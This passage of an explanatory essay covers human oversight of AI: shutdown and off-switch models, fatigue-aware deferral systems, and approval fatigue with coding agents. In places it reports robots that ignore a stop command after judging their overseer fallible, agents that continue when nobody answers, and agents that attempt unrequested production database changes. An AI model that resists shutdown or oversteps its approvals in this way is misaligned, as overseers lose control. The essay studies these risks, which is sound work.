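If the program always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the program runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because she then knows which code it has whenever it asks. This is the best plan, worth 7/4 on average, and it bypasses her half the time.

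If the program could tell her which code it had, she would make the right choice every time. The average would rise to 2, and the program could always wait for her. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the machine can pass on everything it has observed. Passing on only part of it can make the machine defer less than it would with no communication.

A person may therefore seem less competent because the machine has failed to tell her something. The crew of flight 447 had no clear message that their speed readings disagreed, so a check that rated them unready would have partly measured the quality of the display. Before a designer lets a machine bypass a person for deciding badly, it makes sense to test whether she decides well with better information.

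### Should a stop command depend on the robot's opinion?

In all these models, the robot stops only if stopping seems best after it has taken the human's request into account. The stop command is therefore *conditional*, whereas an *unconditional* command stops the robot whatever it believes about the person giving it.

The difference appears when the human says "stop". In the main example, a robot that believes she is wrong 25% of the time still thinks the action is 57% likely to be good after she objects. It carries on because it expects to gain about 1.4 points. If it knew she was wrong only 5% of the time, it would put the chance at 17% and stop. With a conditional command, underestimating the human can be enough to make the robot ignore the off switch.

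Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about conditional stopping, at least where a catastrophe is possible. He compares a machine that stops this way to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, and a machine that cares about people's preferences should take it seriously. The off-switch game can support his view. If the request also made the robot think there was a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, that alone would lower its expected score by about 10 points, far more than the 1.4 it stood to gain.

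But the argument works only if the robot finds the warning credible. A robot that has judged its overseer to be drunk, panicking or confused can explain the request without assuming any danger. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions sufficient to guarantee that such a robot shuts down when it should, including that the human never asks for a shutdown she doesn't need and that the robot knows what she has observed. Few real overseers could meet the first condition, and the second fails whenever the overseer has noticed something the robot's sensors missed.

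The main argument for an unconditional stop command is that people most need to stop a machine when something in it is broken, and the broken part may be the one that evaluates their requests. Carey illustrates this with a robot that has a 10% chance of containing a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. Half the time, the faulty robot causes a loss of 50 points. These losses occur in 5% of all cases and lower the average score by 2.5 points. No other case can yield more than 2 points, so the average score is negative. Adding an ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the switch. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can get 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

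Carey therefore wants the stop command to run through a separate module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify its code rigorously. The module should work even if the robot's goals, beliefs and model of the human are all wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives another reason for the separation, proving that, across a broad class of situations, no single score for the machine to maximise can meet all five standard requirements for a system that accepts correction.

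A hard-coded command can still fail if the robot avoids situations where the command would reach it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. A reward that exactly compensates the robot leaves it indifferent, so any small advantage in avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it. He thinks a robot with no reason to tamper with its stop module is feasible, but he does not design one.

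A robot that always waits and obeys also loses points when the human is wrong. If *e* really is 0.25, it gets 5.5 points per decision instead of 6. If the robot has underestimated her and *e* is really 0.05, it gains 1.5 points by obeying. If these are the only two possibilities, obeying is better on average unless 0.25 is the true value more than three-quarters of the time. With an overseer who is wrong half the time, the robot loses 3 points by obeying, and with the toddler it could lose far more.

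The loss from obeying a fallible person also depends on what happens when the machine stops. In the game, being switched off scores zero, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger. If stopping loses 5 points, obeying the person who is wrong 25% of the time loses 2.25 points per decision instead of 0.5. Designers can reduce this loss by making the stop safer, as Regulation 157's minimum risk manoeuvre is meant to do. They can also decide in advance who gets a stop button, which keeps it away from the toddler without requiring the car to judge an adult's competence during an emergency.

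Thorstad identifies another drawback, which he calls a "safety tax". One way to keep a machine from resisting shutdown is to train it to have no preference about how long it runs. He describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple programs this way to collect coins on a grid. In his example, a program can run for two steps or press a button that gives it three more, enough time to collect more coins. The trained program chooses between the short run and the long one at random, however many coins it gives up. Carey's hard-coded stop doesn't reduce performance until someone uses it, but the robot still has a reason to avoid shutdown. Training the robot to be indifferent to how long it runs removes that reason, but the robot then does worse work even when nobody wants to stop it.

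A robot could always obey a command to stop and still use its judgement about other orders. Most of the benefits that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience come from choosing a better action than the one the human ordered, which doesn't require ignoring a command to stop. Similarly, a car could let a drunk passenger stop it but not drive it.

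## Algorithms that send cases to people according to their fatigue

The robot in the off-switch game has one fixed estimate of how often its human is wrong. Real people's error rates change during the day, and a hospital that divides scans between a program and a radiologist might want to allow for that. The usual method for dividing such cases is *learning to defer*, which means training a model to decide which cases to handle and which to send to a person.

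### The basic rule

A learning-to-defer system has two parts. A classifier works out how likely each possible label is, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A rejector then decides whether to use the classifier's answer or ask the expert. Designers train both parts on past cases for which they have the true label and the expert's answer. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, a wrong answer counts the same whoever gives it, so the best rule is a comparison:

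ask the expert when P(expert is right) ≥ P(classifier's best label is right)

The classifier's and the radiologist's chances of being right both depend on the case. If the classifier gives its answer on a scan an 85% chance of being correct and the radiologist gets scans of that kind right 90% of the time, the algorithm sends the scan to her.

The standard method assumes that her 90% never changes. Suppose it is an average of 95% in the morning and 80% by late afternoon. A fixed rule will still send her the scan at five o'clock, when the classifier would do better. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

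Researchers have tried two ways to account for such changes without the brain and heart sensors that the military systems used. They count how many cases the person has already had, or they check how often the person has recently been right.

### Counting cases

FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, counts cases. Its workload counter starts each session at zero, goes up by one whenever a case goes to the person, and stays the same when the AI handles a case. A curve with two parts then converts the count, *n*, into the person's accuracy. During a short warm-up, accuracy is

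*start* + (*peak* − *start*) × (*n* / *n*₁)²

where *n*₁ is the count at which the person performs best. After that it declines in an S shape:

*floor* + (*peak* − *floor*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂)))

Here *n*₂ is the middle of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's sample curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 cases, the person would reach the peak after handling 10 cases and the middle of the decline after 75.

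The counter never goes down during a session, so an hour of rest while the AI works doesn't lower a reviewer's measured fatigue. Zhang and colleagues assume people recover between sessions.

With a counter like this, comparing the person and the AI one case at a time is no longer the best rule. Suppose a reviewer is right 92% of the time when fresh and 80% of the time after one case. Two cases arrive, and the AI has an 88% chance of being right about the first and a 60% chance of being right about the second.

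| | First case | Second case | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send both to the reviewer | 92% | 80% | 1.72 |
| Send only the second | 88% (AI) | 92% | 1.80 |

The basic rule sends both cases to the reviewer, because the reviewer is better than the AI on each. But sending the first case gains 4 percentage points on that case and loses 12 on the next.

Suppose that, in a longer session, each case sent to the reviewer lowers their accuracy by half a point on every later one. If they will get 20 more cases, sending one now lowers their accuracy on those cases by 10 points in total, so it is worthwhile only if they are more than 10 points better than the AI on the current case. With two more cases to come, an advantage of just over one point is enough. A system that plans well should therefore send the person only the hardest cases early on and can send cases more freely near the end.

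The standard mathematical model for this kind of planning is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. The chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. In FALCON, the state is the current image plus the workload counter, the action is to use the AI or the person, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *constrained* Markov decision process also limits another total, here the number of images sent to the person. To have the AI handle about 40% of the images alone, Zhang and colleagues required the person's share to be between 55% and 65%.

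FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. A neural network receives each image and the current count, and chooses who should answer. The training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the network in small steps towards choices that led to more correct answers. It also applies two penalties, one that grows while the person is getting too many images and one that grows while they are getting too few. Each session uses a new random fatigue curve, so that the network learns to work with people who tire at different rates.

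### How well FALCON works, and on whom

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday objects, colon tissue, microscope images of mouse bone, and photographs sorted by emotion. They compared it with four earlier methods that assume a person's accuracy is constant. The score was accuracy averaged across the range of the AI's share of the work, from none to all. FALCON beat the best earlier method on all four collections, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

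On the everyday objects, they also varied how quickly the person tired and trained every method for each condition:

| How the simulated person tires | FALCON | Best earlier method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Normally | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

The advantage is small when there is little fatigue and grows as fatigue increases, which suggests that FALCON does benefit from tracking it.

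Zhang and colleagues simulated all of the fatigue using assumed curves. To simulate a person's answer, their program replaced the true label with a random wrong one as often as the curve required. Nobody reviewed any images for their section called "Real-world Human Studies". It took a published decline among mammogram readers, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated person labelling colon tissue.

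The simulated person was also equally likely to misjudge easy and difficult images. An image that confuses the AI will often confuse people too, so a real reviewer would probably correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. Each image also added the same amount to the counter, although a deferral system tends to send people the tiring ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and plan to address it. Another useful comparison would be a simple rule that, after each case, requires the person to have a slightly larger advantage over the AI before sending them the next one, since a hospital could check it much more easily than a neural network.

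### Checking the person's recent answers

Mou and colleagues don't assume that fatigue follows a particular curve. In their system, the expert's chance of being right drifts while the task and the classifier stay the same. The best rule is still the comparison above, using the expert's current accuracy. Tracking the drift therefore helps only if the expert goes from better than the classifier to worse, or the reverse. A radiologist whose accuracy slips from 97% to 92% should still get a scan on which the classifier is 85% accurate.

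To track the drift, they use a recurrent neural network, which retains information from one case to the next. With each new case, the network also receives a record of whether the expert's last answer was correct. If the classifier handled the previous case, the network reuses the expert's most recent result.

The most realistic test used records from 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of them became more than 10 points less accurate between the first half and the second. Mou and colleagues chose three of these 18 and simulated an expert from each one's record. They also replayed the workers' real answers:

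| Worker | What happened to their accuracy | Gain over a fixed rule, simulated | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a sharp fall | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | A sudden collapse, then recovery | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 54 | A gradual decline and partial recovery | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

The last gain with real answers is too small to distinguish from chance. Worker 454 also failed four of ten attention checks, so boredom may explain that decline just as well as fatigue.

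Very little of the gain came from feedback about right and wrong answers, and removing all of it reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. The network had trained on each worker's own accuracy curve, so it had already learned when in a session that worker tended to slip. It relied more on this pattern than on detecting fatigue as it happened. Feedback was somewhat more useful when a worker did something unexpected, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points when Mou and colleagues lowered accuracy by 15 points for five images.

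Mou and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment is more discouraging for hospitals. They took the pattern of a radiologist's week from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee doctors, then scaled it to the range of accuracy that real radiologists had shown. The resulting drift in accuracy was too small to change who should read a scan, so they exaggerated it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the system then scored 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a fixed rule. They describe this as a stress test. The need to exaggerate the drift suggests that ordinary tiredness may not justify such a system, although the original pattern was an average over many trainees, which would hide a sharp drop in one person's accuracy on a particular afternoon.

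Recent answers are also weak evidence about someone's current state. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting at least two of five cases wrong. For a reviewer whose accuracy has dropped to 70%, the chance is 47%. If one reviewer in 20 has dropped that far and the rest are still at 90%, only about 23% of the reviewers who got at least two of their last five cases wrong will have dropped. The system also needs to know the right answers, which may take weeks to emerge for a scan.

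### Taking over because the AI is making mistakes

A system can also monitor the AI and bring in a person when the AI starts to go wrong. In the model used by Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, the AI is cheap but unreliable, while the human is reliable but costly and never gets tired.

Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already inspected the code containing that step. They suspect that such errors tend to cluster, because an agent's mistakes stay in the material it works from.

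They represent this with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour. Each error raises that rate by six an hour, and the increase halves every five minutes. Just after a first error, the rate is seven an hour. Ten minutes later it is 2.5, and another error then would raise it to 8.5.

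Yan and colleagues fitted models to 85 coding sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The Hawkes model, which uses error history, predicted the timing and type of errors better than a similar model without it, by 15.3 units of log likelihood (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). This is equivalent to giving each of the 52 errors about a third more probability on average. On a second dataset of 950 agent runs, history also improved predictions of which steps would fail.

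This evidence is promising but limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and the researchers chose this test after exploring the data. In an earlier test with 26 sessions, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. Errors might also cluster because some tasks are hard throughout, rather than because one error causes the next. In that case, recent errors would still be a good reason to call in a person, but correcting them might prevent fewer new ones.

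The experiments on when to take over were all simulated. Yan and colleagues assumed that human checking weakens the effect of past errors, then trained a program to choose how hard the human should check and when control should change hands. On their combined measure of quality, risk and cost, where higher is better, the program scored −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 when the AI kept control throughout. When the human started, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the human kept control. These results show that the method works if checking has the assumed effect, but the researchers did not test that assumption on real agents.

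In the simulation, an overseer can also lose control without anyone judging them unfit. When the AI started in control, increasing the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the human's share of time in control from 76% to 14% and raised the average number of errors per run from 5.1 to 6.2. A company that trains such a program to save money may get less oversight simply because salaries have gone up.

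Handovers in this model also happen at random times, at a rate set by the program. At the highest rate, the average wait for a handover is about 3% of the project's length, or 15 minutes in an eight-hour project. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

Their assumption that the human is reliable is most doubtful when the AI is performing badly. A long run of AI errors gives the person the most work, so by the end they may be as tired as the reviewers FALCON is designed to protect.

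### People the system stops asking

A deferral system that rates someone too low may stop sending them cases, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the rating.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which a system overrates the AI. A language model answers questions, and the system can pass any of them to experts, who the researchers assume are always right. The system can find out whether the model was right only by asking an expert, so a few lucky early answers can make it trust the model too much and stop asking. In tests with 100,000 questions, a system that relied on its best current estimate of the model's accuracy lost 2.5 to 25 times as much as a cautious one that assumed the model was less accurate until it had enough evidence.

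A system can stop consulting a good human reviewer because of a few early mistakes. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, and the system judges the reviewer on their first ten cases. There is a 26% chance that the reviewer gets eight or fewer right. The system would then rate them at 80% or lower and stop consulting them. Over the next 1,000 cases this would cause about 50 extra errors, and the reviewer's rating would never change because they would get no new cases.

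The obvious remedy is to keep sending the person some cases anyway. If the reviewer in the example still got 2% of them, the system would have ten new answers after about 500 cases. If the reviewer turned out to be right only 75% of the time, this would add about two errors per thousand cases overall, far fewer than the 50 from wrongly excluding a good reviewer.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of random exploration where experts come and go and their reliability changes. However, its method chooses at random among all the available options, including the labels the AI could give. With ten labels and two experts, exploring in 12% of cases would send 1% of all cases to each expert and give random labels to 10%. A hospital could not accept random diagnoses, so it would have to limit the exploration to asking people.

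Mou and colleagues recognise that a system that rarely defers to an expert cannot detect when the expert recovers, so they suggest occasional deferrals. Their experiments leave out the effect of workload, because the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on time. An expert who receives no cases tires just as fast as one who receives them all. One test simulates an expert who improves with practice, but the expert improves even when the system sends no cases.

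If real people's skills fade without use, as Bainbridge argued, sending fewer cases helps someone who is tired but harms someone who is out of practice. Both make more mistakes, so a system that tracks only mistakes will treat them the same way. A reviewer who is one point less accurate than the AI and stops getting cases may be ten points worse a year later. An audit would then confirm the low rating, even though the rating helped cause the decline. A beginner might never get enough cases to become good.

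FALCON's minimum share of cases for the person offers some protection against loss of skill, although Zhang and colleagues use it to control costs. A minimum designed to preserve skill would also have to guarantee a mix of cases, including easy ones. People who see only cases that are difficult for the AI may lose their sense of what a normal case looks like.

Sending a reviewer fewer cases also reduces their authority. Mou and colleagues warn that a model which judges an expert unreliable will take over more cases, reducing human oversight if the model is wrong. They say experts should remain able to override it. But in a deferral system, experts may never see the cases the AI keeps, and they can't override decisions they don't know about. Reviewers therefore need a list of the AI's decisions and a way to take back any case on it. The system could still use the fatigue estimate to decide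 which cases to offer them. Cases that reviewers choose for themselves would also provide evidence about people the system had stopped sending cases to, though not a random sample of their work.

Reviewers will use that right only if it is safe for them to be wrong. Mou and colleagues note that an employer could use the records of right and wrong answers to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only to decide who gets a case. Otherwise, a reviewer who suspects that the AI has misread a difficult scan has a good reason not to intervene.

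## AI agents that decide when to ask a person

An AI *agent* is a program built on a language model that works through a long task by using tools, for instance to run commands on a computer or click through websites. Unlike a deferral system such as FALCON, which sends a person whole cases to judge, an agent hands back small decisions as it works, often dozens in an hour. The overseer is usually the user who set the task.

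### Prompts, questions and pauses

Agents return decisions to people in several ways. A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. To do something outside the sandbox, Codex has to ask the user, who can approve that action once or approve all actions of that type for the session. Fixed rules trigger these prompts, whereas a clarifying question comes from the model, which may stop because the request was vague or there are two reasonable ways to proceed.

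Agents that use websites also pause for the user. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in 2025, asks for confirmation before it sends an email or submits a form, and its "watch mode" stops work when the user becomes inactive. The user can take over or stop the agent at any time. But the agent sometimes continues if nobody answers its question, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

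Watch mode checks only that someone is present, as a car's seat sensor does. The other mechanisms don't check even that. Whether a permission prompt appears depends on the action, and the prompt looks the same to a user who has just sat down as to one who has already clicked "approve" 80 times that afternoon.

The companies have published some figures on how people respond. Most concern Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The software company Cosmic quotes the rates for the most complex tasks from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. A *turn* here is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.

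| Claude Code | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 93% in an earlier count | Anthropic |
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% by August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | Anthropic |
| Sessions in which users approved everything automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Anthropic |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic |
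| Turns on the most complex tasks in which the agent asked a question | 16.4% (users interrupted 7.1%) | Cosmic |

Experienced users approve more and also interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may be true of many of them, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched.

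### Replacing the reviewer

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9%. Measuring attention requires planting a bad command and checking who notices it.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automatic checker, which reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The checker missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would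 have blocked 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people may do better in their own work. A second comparison, of real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, also favoured the checker. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the checker. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

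Since August 2026 the checker has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. OpenAI has a similar system, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In the company's example, 720 of 10,000 actions fell outside the sandbox. A second AI agent approved 713 and refused seven. The working agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 actions.

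These systems return the decision to a person at a difficult moment. Claude Code does this after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the user may not have looked at the work for an hour. Bainbridge's plant operators were in much the same position, though a coding agent can wait while the user catches up. When no user is connected, Claude Code ends the session instead.

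### Lapses and choices

A break might help reviewers who overlook dangerous requests because they are tired, but it won't change the minds of those who have decided that reading the prompts isn't worth the effort.

Much of the evidence suggests that users choose not to be asked. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

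In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, though they are evidently able to check things. Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain this, because developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved without close review more often than the rest. They may be the heaviest users, who hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

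Approving prompts without reading every one can be reasonable. Suppose a developer needs ten seconds to read each prompt properly, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer would spend about 2.8 hours reading for each dangerous command found. That is a waste of time if the command would only overwrite a file that takes ten minutes to restore, but well worth it if the command would destroy a company's customer records. Both commands appear in the same kind of prompt, though, and a habit of approving harmless ones without reading them carries over to the dangerous ones.

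Other evidence suggests that people also become less careful without deciding to. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5% as they saw more prompts, although they may also have been in a hurry to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

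Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and reviewers wrote about a fifth fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the changes better than justified trust, because someone who trusted the code for good reason would keep inspecting it just as closely. That argument is weak because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also attract fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved.

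The most detailed evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One knew he was not checking the AI's work and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when she was busy she might not even realise that she wasn't checking. The researchers then asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a *silent defect*, a fault that the visible checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code.

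People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Few of them had skipped checking altogether:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
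| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect without a targeted test. The biggest loss came from people who reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. One defect left refunds out of a customer's bill, and rerunning an example without a refund would not reveal it. These reviewers made some effort and believed it was enough, so they were neither inattentive nor knowingly taking a risk.

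Reviewers often choose a routine that suits ordinary requests, such as approving everything or trusting the tests, and then fail to notice a request that doesn't fit it. Help is therefore most useful at the point where requests change from routine to unusual. Anthropic's figures support this, since users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of plans. Plans leave more room for differences of taste, but people clearly do read questions that seem worth answering.

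In the same study, participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing, but neither reliably showed whether a person would fix the defect. The time they took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they didn't. Those who fixed it also spent more of the time not typing, so an activity monitor might have rated them as idle.

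A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result needs replication.

### Watching the agent's path

Permission prompts interrupt the user, whereas in watch mode the user follows along. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web pages with *dark patterns*, designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. While watching, they could stop the agent or let it continue.

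According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table of results shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a worse result in 2. Some gains were large. For example, people avoided pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. Each condition had only about 11 people per task, so the two worse results could easily be due to chance. Part of the gain may also be due to the choice of Operator, which the researchers picked because it had resisted the tricks best in an earlier test.

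People supervised mainly by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which protected them even from tricks they hadn't spotted. However, they noticed less of the page, even though a camera would have shown them looking at the screen the whole time. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, not the alternatives, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. When the agent asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it, which again suggests that a few well-placed questions get more attention than a constant stream.

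### Measuring the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents. This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and its evidence on lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI. Its remedies are more useful here, because several of them in effect estimate readiness without sensors. An organisation could track whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or whether a reviewer spends no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. It could also plant known errors, called *canaries*, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or a different task.

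Canaries directly test whether a person catches errors. Suppose one reviewer in five has stopped paying attention and misses 86% of canaries, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, while the others miss 10%. After one miss, the chance that a reviewer has stopped paying attention rises from 20% to 68%, and after two in a row to 95%. No brain or eye measurement in the earlier experiments indicates a person's fitness to supervise nearly as reliably. But each canary adds a prompt when reviewers already have too many, and reviewers who learn to expect planted errors may behave differently. Mitchell and colleagues, like Mou and colleagues, also worry that employers could use such records to judge individual workers.

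Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating workload from the surroundings instead, which is the covariate approach from the military research. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who runs the combat systems and also reviews an AI's security alerts for nearly 1,000 devices. The sailor needs no headset because the submarine already records what is happening around it. More than 15 nearby vessels, three manoeuvres in an hour or a torpedo in the water would each set the sailor's estimated load to high. The AI would then handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the most serious ones.

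One objection is that a busy submarine is also where a cyberattack would do the most damage. The design therefore keeps a separate estimate of exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are open and makes the system more likely to interrupt. It also saves every hidden alert for later inspection and sends the sailor some alerts at random to prevent blind trust. Nobody has tested any of this, and Conklin and colleagues describe the link between surroundings and the quality of review as a hypothesis. Their plan for measuring it is also inconsistent, because they exclude some signals that an attacker might manipulate but count the volume of alerts towards the sailor's load. An intruder who flooded the display with trivial alerts could make the system hide more alerts.

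### A database change and a one-second reviewer

Suppose an agent tidying up a company's software asks to delete part of the production database, the live one that customers depend on, because it has classed the data as unused. The user has approved each of the last 30 prompts within about a second. Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes real attempts to change a production database.

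A quick response doesn't by itself show that the user is unready, because a second is enough for a command they have seen a hundred times. But it is a reason to doubt that they will notice this one. The table is based on an assumed 2% chance that the deletion is harmful and 500 hours of work to repair the damage. The 5% is the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands late in a session, and the other figures are invented. The average loss includes any delay.

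| What the system does | Chance of stopping a harmful change | Average loss, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Asks anyway | 5% | 9.5 |
| Waits an hour, then asks | 50% | 6.0 |
| Asks a comprehension question first | 40% | 6.1 |
| Asks another reviewer, which takes half an hour | 60% | 4.5 |
| Proceeds alone | 0% | 10.0 |

Asking a user who isn't ready to decide is hardly better than not asking. The user keeps formal authority and takes the blame, but the agent has in effect already made the decision.

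Waiting is a delayed handback, and it leaves the decision with the user as long as they can end the wait early. It does little harm here because the database works fine without the change. If the change were meant to stop a leak of customer data, waiting an hour might be the worst option in the table.

A comprehension question also leaves the user in charge. "Which customers' records will this delete?" makes them check what the command will do, whereas they would click past "Are you sure?" in a second. The question works only if the answer isn't in the prompt, and an agent that wrote its own questions could make them too easy. A user who answers wrongly should get a clearer explanation and another try. If they still insist on running the command, the company may also want a colleague's approval, as it might for a large payment.

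When an agent asks a colleague instead of the user, a person still makes the decision, but the user loses authority over it, so the user should be told and be able to object. The company should set a rota for which colleague the agent asks, because an agent rewarded for getting approvals would do best by asking whoever is most likely to agree.

An agent that proceeds without asking takes the decision away from people, unless someone has given it permission in advance for that kind of change and can withdraw that permission. Silence is not permission, so an agent that continues when nobody answers its question should not go ahead with a deletion.

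Anthropic's automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If it did as well here, letting it decide would cut the average loss to 1.7 hours, less than any of the human options. But in most of the misses the company examined, the checker had detected the danger and misjudged whether the user had agreed to it, a question the user can answer in a way no checker can. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It would be sensible to let the checker handle the 30 routine prompts and leave the deletion to the user, who would then see it as something unusual.

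The agent could also make a backup first. If restoring it takes two hours, a harmful deletion loses two hours instead of 500, and the average loss is only about two and a half minutes even if the agent proceeds without asking. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

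### Keeping the estimate away from the agent

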